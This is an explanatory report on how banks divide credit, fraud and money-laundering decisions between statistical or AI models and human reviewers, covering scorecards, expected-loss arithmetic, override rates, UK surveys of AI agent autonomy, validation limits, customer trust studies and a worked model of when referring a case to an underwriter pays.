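# Human review and full automation in bank risk decisions: safety and accountability

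## How banks make risk decisions, and the degrees of automation

A bank makes a risk decision when it decides who may borrow and on what terms, which payments to let through, or which customers to investigate. It must do so without knowing whether a borrower will repay, whether the person using a card owns it, or whether a string of transfers hides the proceeds of a crime. Large banks use statistical models to estimate these probabilities. Some decisions are fully automated, meaning that the model's output takes effect without any person considering the individual case. In other cases, called augmentation, the model informs or prepares a decision that a person makes.

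Most of the largest US banks were scoring credit applications by the end of the 1970s, so the current dispute is about which decisions to automate and with what checks. Supporters of automation point to its speed and consistency. Supporters of human review reply that some relevant facts never reach a database, and that refused applicants should be able to appeal to someone who can change the decision. Judging either claim requires knowing where in the process a person could step in.

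### One loan application, from form to answer

Suppose someone applies on a bank's website for a personal loan of £8,000, with no collateral. The bank gathers data from three sources, listed in Bank of Scotland's *Credit scoring guide* for customers: the application form, the applicant's record on any accounts already held with the bank, and a file from a credit reference agency. These agencies (called credit bureaus in the US) collect repayment records from lenders and supply them to subscribers.

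The bank then checks that the applicant exists and is not an impostor. Equifax's *Understanding your credit information and how lenders use it*, a consumer guide from one of the agencies, places this step before any judgement about repayment. Typical checks include name and address verification and a search for duplicate applications, according to the *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024), a handbook for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor. A bank may also use a fraud score from a separate model that looks for signs of fraud in the application.

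Affordability differs from creditworthiness because a person with a perfect credit record may still earn too little to afford another repayment. Of the 70 consumer lenders that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed in 2016, 40 assessed the two separately and 30 combined them, according to the FCA's *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2017).

The bank then computes a score. In the simplest kind of model, a scorecard, the applicant gets points for each attribute, such as years in the same job, owning or renting, and past missed payments, and the total is the score. The points come from statistical analysis of how earlier borrowers with those attributes repaid. A bank usually needs more than one scorecard. *Installment Lending* (2016), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, describes an application system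 with seven scorecards: one for people with little credit history, three for people with past delinquencies and three for people with longer, cleaner records.

A score on its own only ranks applicants by risk. An applicant with a score of 680 is a better risk than one with 640, but neither number is a probability of default. To estimate that probability, the bank must calibrate the score against the default rates it observes. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024) gives an example in which a credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, but the bank finds five. The score may still rank applicants correctly, but the bank's prices and loss forecasts would be badly wrong.

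The system compares the result with the cut-off, which is the score or probability at which the bank's rule changes from approving to declining. It also applies policy rules that are separate from the score. First Direct's *Credit scoring*, another page for customers, gives the example of an applicant whom the bank may decline because it has direct evidence that they managed credit products poorly in the past. Strength in one area of a score can offset weakness in another, but an applicant who fails a policy rule is declined however good the rest of the file is. The Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) draws this contrast between scoring and the older practice of loan officers, and policy rules keep such pass-or-fail requirements in the automated system.

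The system can approve an application, refuse it, or refer it to a person when the rules do not allow the system to decide. The OCC reports that most large retail lenders automatically approve applicants with high scores and reject those with low scores, and send borderline cases to underwriters, the employees who assess applications. Smaller banks with few applications tend to treat the score as one input among many. If our applicant is referred, they might have to send payslips or explain a missed payment before an underwriter decides.

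### Expected loss, and two ways of being wrong

The probability of default is the model's estimate of the chance that a borrower will fail to repay within a set period, which is one year in the international capital rules. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005), from the body of supervisors that writes those rules, combines it with two other quantities. Exposure at default is the amount the borrower owes at the moment of default. Loss given default is the share of that amount the bank will fail to recover. Multiplied together they give the expected loss:

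Expected loss = probability of default × exposure at default × loss given default

Suppose the £8,000 applicant has a 4% probability of default, and that on default they would still owe the whole sum and the bank would be unable to recover 75% of it. The expected loss is 0.04 × £8,000 × 0.75, or £240. This is an average, since the borrower either repays or costs the bank about £6,000. Over a thousand such loans, the bank should expect about 40 defaults and £240,000 of losses. If the same borrower pledged a car and the loss given default fell to 30%, the expected loss would drop to £96, even though the probability of default stayed the same. The Basel Committee notes that banks regard expected losses as a cost of doing business, which they cover through pricing and provisions. Capital is there for losses above that level. The text of the rules published by the Bank for International Settlements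 (BIS, 2026) still uses the same three components.

With any such rule, a bank will sometimes lend to someone who then defaults (a false approval) or refuse someone who would have repaid (a false rejection). A stricter cut-off reduces false approvals but increases false rejections. Neither error proves that anyone judged badly, since on average one in 25 borrowers with a 4% risk of default will default.

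In the example, a false approval costs the bank £6,000, while a false rejection costs it only the profit it would have made on the loan, perhaps a few hundred pounds. The bank's accounts don't include the applicant's own loss. The bank can count its false approvals because defaults appear in its records within months. But a refused applicant borrows elsewhere or goes without, and the bank usually never finds out whether that person would have repaid. It therefore has to estimate its false rejections, which makes it hard to compare models with human reviewers fairly.

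### Hard and soft information, and overrides

Much of the case for human review rests on the distinction between hard and soft information, which Liberti and Petersen (2018) survey in *Information*. Hard information is recorded as data a model can use, such as income, account balances or a payment history. Soft information is difficult to codify, such as a business owner's account of a lawsuit or a loan officer's sense of whether the owner is honest. Scoring honesty out of five does not make it hard information, because two officers may score the same owner differently. The context in which hard information is collected does not matter, so one person can collect it and another person, or a machine, can use it to make the decision. The person who collects soft information is often also the one who makes the decision.

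Hard and soft information are ends of a continuum, and soft information can be made harder. American credit agencies of the nineteenth century condensed the opinions of local merchants, lawyers and bankers about a trader into standard ratings, which they sold to distant suppliers who had never met the trader. Liberti and Petersen call this hardening. It let suppliers extend trade credit over much greater distances, but without the information that the ratings left out.

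An override occurs when a person decides against the model. In a low-side override, the person approves a case the model would decline, and in a high-side override, they decline one the model would approve. The FDIC sorts overrides by motive: informational, where the person knows a fact outside the score; policy, where management has a special rule for certain applications; and intuitional, where the person trusts their own judgement over the model's. The usual measures are the share of applicants above the cut-off whom the bank refuses and the share below it whom the bank accepts.

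The OCC handbook illustrates this with a hypothetical table in which the cut-off is a score of about 650. The bank refused 110 of the 1,160 applicants above the cut-off, a high-side override rate of 9.5%, and approved 72 of the 572 below it, a low-side override rate of 12.6%. Of the loans made just below the cut-off, 8% went bad, compared with 5% of those just above it. The OCC recommends this comparison because applicants whom underwriters pick by hand from just below the cut-off should do better than those who barely pass. In this example they did worse, but that does not show that the underwriters chose badly among low scorers, because nobody knows how the 350 applicants refused in the same score band would have done.

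### Other decisions, other constraints

A personal loan is only one of the decisions in question. The table compares it with four others.

| Decision | Volume and speed | Stakes | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal loan | High volume; seconds to days | Thousands of pounds for the bank, access to credit for the applicant | The bank can reconsider a refusal, but cannot easily call back money it has lent |
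| Small-business loan | Lower volume; hours to weeks | A larger sum, and sometimes the firm's survival | As above, though a late reversal may not help a firm short of cash |
| Large corporate loan | Few cases; weeks or months | Millions on a single borrower | The parties can renegotiate terms, but the money is out |
| Blocked card payment | Very high volume; a fraction of a second | Usually a small sum, plus the customer's inconvenience | The bank can lift a block in minutes; a fraudulent payment may be gone for good |
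| Money-laundering alert | High volume; days or weeks | Legal penalties for the bank, a closed account or a report to the authorities for the customer | Staff can reopen a dismissed alert; a closed account does lasting harm |

Whether a person or a model makes a decision depends a good deal on how many cases there are and how much they vary. The Federal Reserve observed that a scoring system costs a lender little more to run on a few million cases than on a few hundred, whereas multimillion-dollar business loans tend to differ so much that only case-by-case judgement is practical. Small-business lending lies in between, with enough similar cases to build a model and enough soft information to justify a visit from a loan officer. Card payment decisions are automated because nobody can study a transaction while the customer waits at the till. In money-laundering checks, the model's alert only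 opens a case for an investigator.

### Four degrees of automation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added that a designer must choose which functions to automate as well as how far, and that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them. For example, a bank can fully automate data gathering and analysis and still leave the decision to a person. Four degrees of automation are enough to classify bank decisions.

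At the lowest degree of automation, the model only provides information. A corporate lender, for example, reads the estimated probability of default alongside the borrower's accounts and meeting notes, then decides. At the next degree, the system recommends approving or declining, and a person must agree before anything happens. This is the usual form of human in the loop, in which a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect.

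At the third degree, the system acts unless a person stops it. That person is "on the loop", monitoring the system and able to step in. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) gives financial fraud detection as a case where this arrangement can limit risk without slowing operations. At the fourth degree, the system acts alone and nobody watches individual decisions. The third degree can be close to the fourth in practice. If the person monitoring sees only totals, each blocked payment is still a fully automated decision, because nobody considered that customer's case.

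A bank will use several of these degrees at once. The 12 personal-loan providers in the FCA survey estimated that, on average, 46% of their decisions involved no manual step, 36% were automated and then reviewed, and 18% were manual throughout. A customer with a loan application, a card and a business overdraft can encounter all four degrees in a year.

People also act before and after the decision. Beforehand, managers set the cut-off by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses, and that choice affects every later applicant without anyone reviewing individual files. Afterwards, a refused applicant may appeal. Bank of Scotland offers to review further supporting information but does not promise a different answer. Appeals can correct only wrongful refusals, because people who were wrongly approved have no reason to complain.

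### From loan officers to AI agents

For most of banking's history, a loan officer decided whether to lend, often from personal knowledge of the borrower. The traditional checklist was the "five Cs": character, capacity to repay, capital, collateral and conditions. Early scoring systems gave applicants points for occupation or home ownership, and lenders approved anyone whose total passed a threshold. According to Kiviat (2019), the designers chose some of those attributes because they saw them as signs of moral fibre.

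Histories usually date the statistical approach to 1941, when David Durand, a doctoral student, applied discriminant analysis to instalment loans from several dozen lenders. This technique finds the mix of attributes that best separates two groups. Poon (2017) doubts that later systems owed much to Durand. Commercial scoring began in the late 1950s at large retail stores and finance companies. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 made it illegal to refuse credit because of race, sex, marital status or religion, and Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* presents the move to data-driven lending as a natural next step. Scoring later spread to mortgages and small-business loans.

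Some lenders still use judgemental lending, in which a person assesses each case without an automated decision. The Family Building Society, for example, tells mortgage brokers on its *Credit Scores?* page, updated in November 2025, that it does not credit-score applications and that its underwriters assess each one.

Banks adopted machine learning as a new technique within an existing routine. In 2005, the FDIC's *Fair Lending Implications* described a neural network that kept adjusting its own weights and cut-off score. By 2024, the most common model type in British finance was gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. It made up 32% of the AI uses that firms reported for the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include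 language models, made up 17%. Language models can process the letters, accounts and call notes that scorecards left out, so they can turn soft information into hard data on a scale no credit agency could manage. This raises again the old question of what gets lost in the conversion.

AI agents plan and carry out a series of steps, such as gathering documents and updating records, with little or no prompting in between. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, meets a high-risk situation or needs consent. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. A bank must choose a degree of automation once for each application when it uses a scorecard, but at every step when it uses an agent that requests the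 payslips, queries a discrepancy and drafts the recommendation.

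## Where banks let AI decide, and why much of it only advises

Most British financial firms now use AI agents, but very few let an agent act with little supervision. The Bank of England and the FCA published their fourth survey of AI in finance on 26 October 2026. Of the firms that answered the questions about agents, 80% had deployed them and another 14% planned to within a year. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, meaning agents that start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement.

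DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports degrees of autonomy between advice and full automation. Agents supported decisions at 80% of firms, carried out actions within preset rules at 46%, and needed a person's approval for certain actions at 22%. The most common agents help staff with office work and coding. No more than 9% of firms used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes. Approving a loan would presumably count as approving a customer outcome.

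The sample is small, and the firms reported the figures themselves. The survey received responses from 196 firms, including insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and 105 of them completed the full version, which contained the questions on agents. The 2% with broadly autonomous agents is therefore about two firms.

### Shares of use cases and shares of decisions

In the previous survey, in 2024, the Bank of England and the FCA asked 118 firms, 50 of them UK banks, about their AI use cases, meaning separate applications such as a fraud filter or a chatbot. The firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of use cases and full autonomy in 2%. They described 24% as semi-autonomous, where the system makes a range of decisions alone but leaves critical or ambiguous ones to a person. The published wording, "24% of those", may instead mean 24% of the 55%, or about 13% of all use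 cases. The 2% in 2024 is a share of use cases, while the 2% in 2026 is a share of firms, so the match is not evidence that the level of automation stayed the same.

The share of use cases that are automated is also a poor guide to how many decisions a person sees. Suppose a bank has 50 AI use cases, and only one, which judges 3 million card payments a day, is fully automated. The other 49 each prepare 1,000 recommendations a day for staff. Full automation then accounts for 2% of the bank's use cases and more than 98% of its decisions. In the FCA's survey, 46% of personal-loan decisions had no manual step, far more than the 2% of use cases that are autonomous would suggest. Some firms may also leave ordinary scorecards out when they count their AI.

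A few large firms account for much of any total of this kind. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that ten firms had 43% of all the AI systems in the 2026 survey, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. Firms rated about 7% of their systems as highly material, meaning very important to customers or to the firm's finances. That share was 16% in 2024. It fell because the number of less important systems grew faster than the number of highly material ones, which also rose. Operations and IT now make up about 31% of the total.

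Regulators nevertheless expect AI to be used for more important decisions. In an April letter to ministers, Breeden and Woods (2026), two deputy governors of the Bank of England, said adoption was moving into uses that matter more for financial stability, such as credit risk assessment and trading.

### AI prepares the file and people set the allowance

Accounting for bad loans is one area where AI only advises. US accounting rules require a bank to hold an allowance, which is an estimate of the losses it expects on loans it has already made. Lugo (2026) reports in *Banks are using AI to review loans* that banks use AI for the routine work on each loan file. The AI refreshes the borrower's credit score, updates the value of the property behind the loan, checks whether that property is up for sale, and matches terms across documents. People still decide how large the allowance should be. Lugo's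 July 2026 account is based on interviews with accounting advisers who work with many banks but named none.

One of them, Gabe Nachand of the accounting firm Baker Tilly, said AI can produce a figure for the allowance, but the bank may be unable to explain it. Auditors and regulators want to know which factors went into the estimate, how they became a number, and why one loan differs from another. Nachand expected regulators to want an AI estimate to run alongside the bank's existing method for a long time before they fully trusted it.

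The person who sets the allowance still depends on what the AI has gathered. Suppose a borrower owes $300,000 and has a 2% chance of defaulting over the life of the loan. If the bank could recover $270,000 by selling the property, the loss given default is 10% and the expected loss is $600. If the property would actually sell for only $210,000, the loss given default is 30% and the expected loss is $1,800. If every file had an error like this, the person would start from figures that left out two-thirds of the expected losses. Nachand had not seen a bank correct its accounts because of bad data from an AI model, and pointed out that people also make errors when they enter data by hand.

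Similarly, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays the *Financial Times*. Either bank may handle loans or card payments differently.

### What bankers expect by 2031

Many bankers expect this arrangement to change. Gibson (2026) reports in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* that 76% of 300 banking leaders expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. The research firm FT Longitude surveyed the leaders, who came from 31 countries, in June and July 2026. The research was sponsored by SAS, which sells software for managing risk and fraud, and Microsoft, which sells cloud computing and AI. Both would gain if banks automated more decisions or bought tools to supervise the new systems.

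Accounts differ on exactly what the bankers agreed to. Gibson refers to "risk and credit decisions". EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) uses "credit or risk", which a bank could satisfy without automating any lending. SAS (2026) says in a German press release that three-quarters of banks consider autonomous decisions in risk management likely in the medium term. A banker who expects AI to adjust credit-card limits unaided could agree with all three versions and still expect people to approve every corporate loan.

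The respondents probably had something newer than credit scoring in mind, since only 10% said that their banks already use AI in this way, according to EconoTimes. If they had counted the automatic approvals of high scorers that the OCC described, the figure would probably have been much higher. The 76% is best read as a forecast about more capable systems, and the bankers who made it have some influence over whether it comes true.

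The same bank executives reported weak controls. Only 18% had fully operational governance for AI built into their processes, and 42% had no defined "kill switch" to turn off a model that crosses preset limits. Just 19% monitored in real time for drift, the change in a model's behaviour or accuracy as conditions change. 63% said they would be willing to use a model whose reasoning they could not see if it performed better than one they could explain, even though banks often cite the need for explanations as a reason for caution.

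### Safety: validation and scarce data

Before a bank relies on a model, people who did not build it check that it works as intended. Banks call this validation. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables with banks and insurers on what was slowing AI adoption. Several participants said that traditional validation could not keep up as generative AI and agents spread. Validators have usually tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, but participants no longer thought this workable for the most complex models. They suggested putting more effort into testing whole systems, monitoring their results and limiting what they can do. The use of agents also led to doubts about the idea of a human in the loop.

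Buying a model makes the problem worse. Wraight reports that in the 2026 survey, 77% of firms said they had deep knowledge of the AI they built themselves, but only 24% said the same of AI from outside suppliers. For supplied AI, 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the highly material systems, up from 35% in 2024. These are the systems where a mistake would do the most harm.

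This is a good reason to be careful with a model, but it only partly justifies limiting the model to advice. If a bank cannot tell whether a model is reliable, the underwriter who reads its recommendation usually cannot either. A reviewer who has only the information the model used may pass on its mistakes. The advisory role is more useful as a trial, because the bank can record what the model would have done and compare that with what happened. A trial can end once the results are good enough, so it does not justify keeping a person in the decision forever.

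Large loans are harder to automate because trials of this kind produce too little evidence. Suppose a bank has 200 corporate borrowers, and its model puts each one's probability of default at 1% a year. If borrowers default independently, the bank should expect two defaults in a year and has a 13% chance of seeing none. If the true probability is 2%, it should expect four defaults but still has a 24% chance of seeing two or fewer. A year of results would often fail to show that the model had understated the risk by half. Companies also tend to fail together in a recession, so even several years of results may be misleading.

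With 100,000 personal loans and a predicted default rate of 4%, by contrast, the bank should expect about 4,000 defaults, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than 130 either way. If the true rate were 4.5%, the bank would see about 4,500 defaults and know that something was wrong. Banks also have plenty of data for training consumer models. For an experiment at a German savings bank, described below, researchers trained a model on more than a million past loans. At the roundtables, the complaint about scarce customer data came from insurers, who may hear from a customer only at renewal or when there is a claim, while banks see their customers' transactions all the time.

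Scarce data therefore justify keeping a person in charge of decisions on large corporate loans for longer than on personal loans. They do not prove that the person judges better, because a credit committee also sees few defaults and has just as little evidence to check its own record. But the committee's members can read a contract, question the borrower's managers and ask for better terms, which may matter more than a precise estimate of default risk.

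### Liability and habit

Banks also have legal reasons to involve people. In the European Union, for example, data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems. These rules are meant to protect applicants, but they can also lead a bank to add a reviewer just to comply, whether or not the reviewer improves decisions.

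Firms in the 2024 survey named data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. Several roundtable participants said that the privacy assessments sometimes required of them had slowed them down, and that differences between British, American and European rules raised their costs. Yet participants generally supported the approach of the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Breeden and Woods recall that many respondents to a consultation launched in 2022 saw no regulatory barriers to safe adoption. The law makes some kinds of automation slower and more expensive, but it does not explain why a bank would keep people involved in decisions it could lawfully automate.

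Caution inside banks also helps explain why much of their AI only advises. Banks separate the staff who take risks, such as lenders, from a "second line" that checks those risks. Participants in the roundtables said that the second line was still wary of AI and that this might be delaying its use. They disagreed about whether this caution was optimal or even avoidable, and gave two possible causes. One was a shortage of people who understand the technology, which is a safety concern because a team that cannot assess a model is right to hold it back. The other was a wish to be able to prove compliance comprehensively, which has more to do with liability because a bank may already have a safe model and lack only the paperwork to satisfy a supervisor.

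Habit is harder to identify, since few bankers would give it as a reason. The clearest sign would be a bank that had good evidence for a model, faced no legal obstacle, and still required a signature on every case. Some human review surely persists out of habit, but the surveys do not measure how much. Human decisions are not always left over from an earlier era, since one Chinese lender tried full automation and then went back to them.

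### Whether customers trust a person more

Banks also worry about their reputation and about losing customers who dislike being judged by a machine. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that customers respond to a banker's involvement. The researchers worked with a large German savings bank that was considering a new product in which customers would invest in other people's personal loans. The people receiving advice in the experiment were therefore deciding whether to fund a borrower, not applying for credit themselves.

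In one experiment, 27 bankers each assessed ten past loans, once alone and once after seeing the AI's rating of the risk. The bankers had the final say, and in 30% of cases their final decision on whether to invest disagreed with the AI's. Their involvement did not significantly change the accuracy of the advice. With only 27 bankers and 24 loans, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

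The researchers then recruited customers at two branches in late 2021 and analysed the choices of 130 of them. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, then received advice and decided again. Customers were told at random that the advice came from an AI, a banker working with an AI, or a banker. On the four loans where the AI and the banker had given identical advice, 79.2% of final decisions followed it when the banker had the final say, and 68.3% when it came from the AI alone. Customers also followed the banker more across all ten loans, after accounting for the differences in advice. The effect was stronger for riskier loans.

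Customers did not seem to think the banker's advice was better. They followed it about as often when nobody mentioned the AI, so the combination of banker and AI was not what persuaded them. In a further online experiment, Yang and colleagues traced the effect mainly to emotional trust in the source of the advice. This trust helps customers when the advice is good, as seven of the ten recommendations were here. But it could also make them follow bad advice more readily, so adding a banker only to win trust would make customers more compliant without making them safer.

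Applicants for credit are in a different position because they cannot choose whether a refusal applies to them. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. They surveyed 777 people in the United States and gave each person one of four imagined decisions. In the mortgage case, a lender assessed the risk of default to set a high or low interest rate. Of the people given this case, 72.5% found it acceptable for an employee to make the assessment and 46.2% for an automated system to do so.

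The reasons people gave resemble the arguments over soft information. Some said an employee could recognise that a young adult, an immigrant or a gig worker may have a short credit history without being a bad risk. Others worried about an employee's prejudices or mood. Supporters of automation valued its speed and thought it would treat everyone alike, while critics expected it to learn past discrimination from its data. People accepted human and automated decisions about equally for health insurance premiums (49% and 48%), so they were not hostile to automation in general.

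Bosri and colleagues asked people in the mortgage case to choose between an accurate system that favoured one group and a fairer one that made more mistakes, and 75% preferred the more accurate options. Many people who are uneasy about automated decisions therefore still care a great deal about accuracy, and evidence that a system is accurate might win some of them over.

The study has limits as a guide for banks. The mortgages were hypothetical, so nobody had to wait longer or pay more for a human decision. Participants also compared a person with a machine and did not consider the arrangement many banks use, where a system decides clear cases and refers the rest to a person. An applicant might be happy with an automated approval and want a person only after a refusal.

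### Cost and speed

The main reasons to let AI decide are to save money and time. Firms in the 2024 survey expected the benefits of AI to grow most over the next three years in efficiency, productivity and costs. These reasons are strongest where banks make many small decisions. Suppose an underwriter spends half an hour on each application for an £8,000 loan, which costs the bank £20, or 0.25% of the loan. Reviewing 100,000 applications a year would cost £2 million and occupy about 30 full-time staff. By comparison, a week's work on a £5 million corporate loan might cost £2,000, or 0.04% of the loan.

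Even the £20 review could be worth paying for. In the earlier example, each false approval cost the bank £6,000, so the reviews would pay for themselves if they prevented one false approval in every 300 applications. At a default rate of 4%, about 12 of those 300 applicants would default, and the underwriter would need to catch one of them without turning away good borrowers. Whether underwriters can do that depends on their skill and may vary by type of loan. The calculation also leaves out lost business, since an applicant who has to wait may accept another lender's offer.

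If AI prepares the file and cuts the underwriter's work from half an hour to five minutes, the bank can afford to keep a person involved in many more decisions. But that person then has only five minutes to notice the AI's mistakes.

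## Dividing cases between the model and the reviewer

A bank that can afford some human review has to choose which cases to refer to a reviewer. Large lenders usually refer the borderline ones. How wide the borderline range should be depends on what each kind of error costs and how good the reviewer is, and with some reviewers it is best to refer no cases at all.

### Where the cut-off comes from

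Take the £8,000 personal loan again. A default costs the bank £6,000, and suppose the bank earns £800 on a loan that the borrower repays. If p is the probability of default, the expected value of approving is:

(1 − p) × £800 − p × £6,000 = £800 − £6,800p

Declining a loan earns the bank nothing, so it should approve whenever the expected profit from lending is above zero, which happens when the probability of default, p, is below 800/6,800, or 11.8%. In general, if a repaid loan earns m and a default loses L, the cut-off is m/(m + L).

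The cut-off is far below 50% because a false approval costs 7.5 times as much as a false rejection. Of 100 applicants just above the cut-off, with a 12% probability of default, about 88 would repay and earn the bank £70,400, while the other 12 would cost it £72,000. The bank therefore refuses all 100, including the 88 or so who would have repaid. The cut-off also depends on the bank's prices. If competition cut the margin to £400, the cut-off would fall to 6.3%, and the bank would start refusing people it previously accepted, even though their credit records had not changed.

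### When a referral pays

Now add an underwriter who costs £40 a case, approves 85% of the applicants who would repay and stops 50% of those who would default. A referral then earns £800 on 85% of the good borrowers and loses £6,000 on half of the bad ones:

0.85 × (1 − p) × £800 − 0.5 × p × £6,000 − £40 = £640 − £3,680p

Referring an applicant is worth more than automatic approval once p exceeds about 5.1%, and more than declining until p reaches about 17.4%. The bank should therefore approve automatically below 5.1%, refer applicants between those figures to a reviewer, and decline automatically above 17.4%.

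The bank should not send the applicant with a 4% probability of default to an underwriter, even though this underwriter catches half of all defaulters. Among 300 such applicants, the underwriter would stop six defaults and save £36,000, but would also turn away about 43 people who would have repaid, losing about £34,600 in profit. The reviews would cost another £12,000, leaving the bank about £10,600 worse off.

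A second reviewer, by comparison, is close to a rubber stamp, approving 95% of good borrowers and stopping only 10% of bad ones. Referring an applicant to this person is worth £720 − £6,160p. This beats automatic approval only when p is above 12.5%. Declining, which is always worth zero, is already the better choice at that point, so no value of p makes the referral worthwhile. The table shows the expected value per applicant of each choice.

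| Probability of default | Approve automatically | Refer to the skilled underwriter | Refer to the near rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £664 | £566 | £597 |
| 4% | £528 | £493 | £474 |
| 8% | £256 | £346 | £227 |
| 12% | −£16 | £198 | −£19 |
| 15% | −£220 | £88 | −£204 |
| 20% | −£560 | −£96 | −£512 |

Review is most useful at the cut-off, where the skilled underwriter adds £207 a case. To justify the £40 cost of a review there, a reviewer's approval rate must be at least 5.7 percentage points higher for good borrowers than for bad ones. The skilled underwriter approves 85% of good borrowers and 50% of bad ones, a gap of 35 points. The near rubber stamp approves 95% and 90%, a gap of only 5. A reviewer who tossed a coin would override the model in about half of cases and have a gap of zero, so a high override rate isn't evidence of skill. A bank can't know whether to refer any applicants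 for review until it has measured this gap.

*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives the same three bands for a medical decision but assumes that manual review is free of errors. Under that assumption, the bank in this example should refer everyone between 0.7% and 95% to the underwriter.

The calculation assumes that p is accurate, that every default costs the same and that the underwriter's time is unlimited. It also leaves out applicants who go elsewhere while they wait. The most doubtful assumption is that the underwriter is equally accurate at every value of p. Borderline files may well be harder to judge, and a reviewer who sees a low probability on the screen may just agree with it (automation bias). If the underwriter stopped only 30% of bad borrowers instead of 50%, the referral range would shrink to between 8.3% and 13.1%. Later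 sections cover the field evidence on how skilled real loan officers are.

A similar comparison applies to single items in a loan file, such as an income figure that AI has read from a payslip. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a person should check an item when the probability that it is correct is below 1 − r − c/L, where r is the error rate that remains after checking, c is the cost of a check and L is the cost of an error. Suppose a check costs £2 and leaves 1% of items wrong. If a misread income costs £200 on average, someone should check the income figure when the probability that it is correct is below 98%. If a misread postcode costs £4, the threshold is 49%, so items in the same file can need different thresholds.

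### Borderline scores and uncertain scores

A borderline score is close to the cut-off, while an uncertain score is based on little evidence and can fall anywhere. Suppose Anna's probability of default is 12%, estimated from 50,000 similar borrowers, and Ben's is 4%, estimated from 25 similar borrowers, one of whom defaulted. Anna's score is borderline, but the bank knows the default rate among people like her almost exactly. Ben's score is uncertain, even though he looks like a clear approval, because with so few similar borrowers the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 20%.

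*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of uncertainty. One is randomness in events themselves, such as which borrowers will lose their jobs next year. The other is the model's limitations, which come from its design or from too little data. A reviewer can rarely do anything about the first but may be able to reduce the second, for instance by asking an applicant who has just moved from another country for their credit record there.

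Shannon entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is a poor way to choose which loan applications to refer to underwriters if a bank uses it alone. It runs from zero, when the model puts the probability of default at 0% or 100%, to one, when it puts the probability at 50%. A bank that referred every case with an entropy of at least 0.9 would send its underwriters applicants with a probability of default between about 32% and 68%. In the loan example, the bank should decline all of these applicants even if the underwriter recommends approval. Applicants at the 11.8% cut-off have an entropy of only 0.52, so nobody would review them.

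Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the model's choice after hearing their opinion. Consulting someone therefore has no value if nothing they might say would change the best action, however much they know. For an applicant with a 2% probability of default, an objection from the skilled underwriter should raise the estimate to 6.4%. That is still below the cut-off, so the bank should lend anyway. The underwriter's opinion can change the right decision only when the initial estimate is between 3.8% and 18.5%, and the £40 fee narrows that range to the 5.1% to 17.4% found earlier.

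Shah and colleagues tested the idea on chest X-rays, with five radiologists and a model judging five conditions. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the cases where a radiologist improved the prediction tended to be the ones where review had value. The researchers then weighted a false alarm five times as heavily as a missed disease, which moved the decision threshold to a probability of 83%, where few of the model's estimates lay. On average, 97.4% of the cases with the sharpest disagreement between radiologist and model then had no estimated review value, even though the radiologists knew as much as before. The experiment covered only X-rays, but the proof applies to any choice among a fixed set of actions, and lending errors have similarly unequal costs.

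By this test, Anna should go to an underwriter because almost any reliable new fact about her would decide her case. Ben should go too if someone can find out more about him, since his plausible range extends past the cut-off. If his range were only 0.1% to 3%, the bank could approve him without a review despite the limited evidence.

Banks can also choose what the reviewer sees. Sargeant and colleagues compare withholding an uncertain prediction with showing it beside a warning flag. Withholding it stops the reviewer from relying on a weak estimate but also deprives them of any information it contains. Either way, referring cases because the prediction is uncertain can disproportionately affect groups about whom the bank has less data, which raises questions of discrimination.

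### Models that learn when to defer

The loan example used one figure for the underwriter's skill. Researchers working on "learning to defer" try to estimate that skill case by case, so that a system can use it along with the model's confidence to decide which cases to refer. An older approach, which dates back to a 1970 paper by Chow, refers a case whenever the model's confidence is too low, even if the reviewer would do no better.

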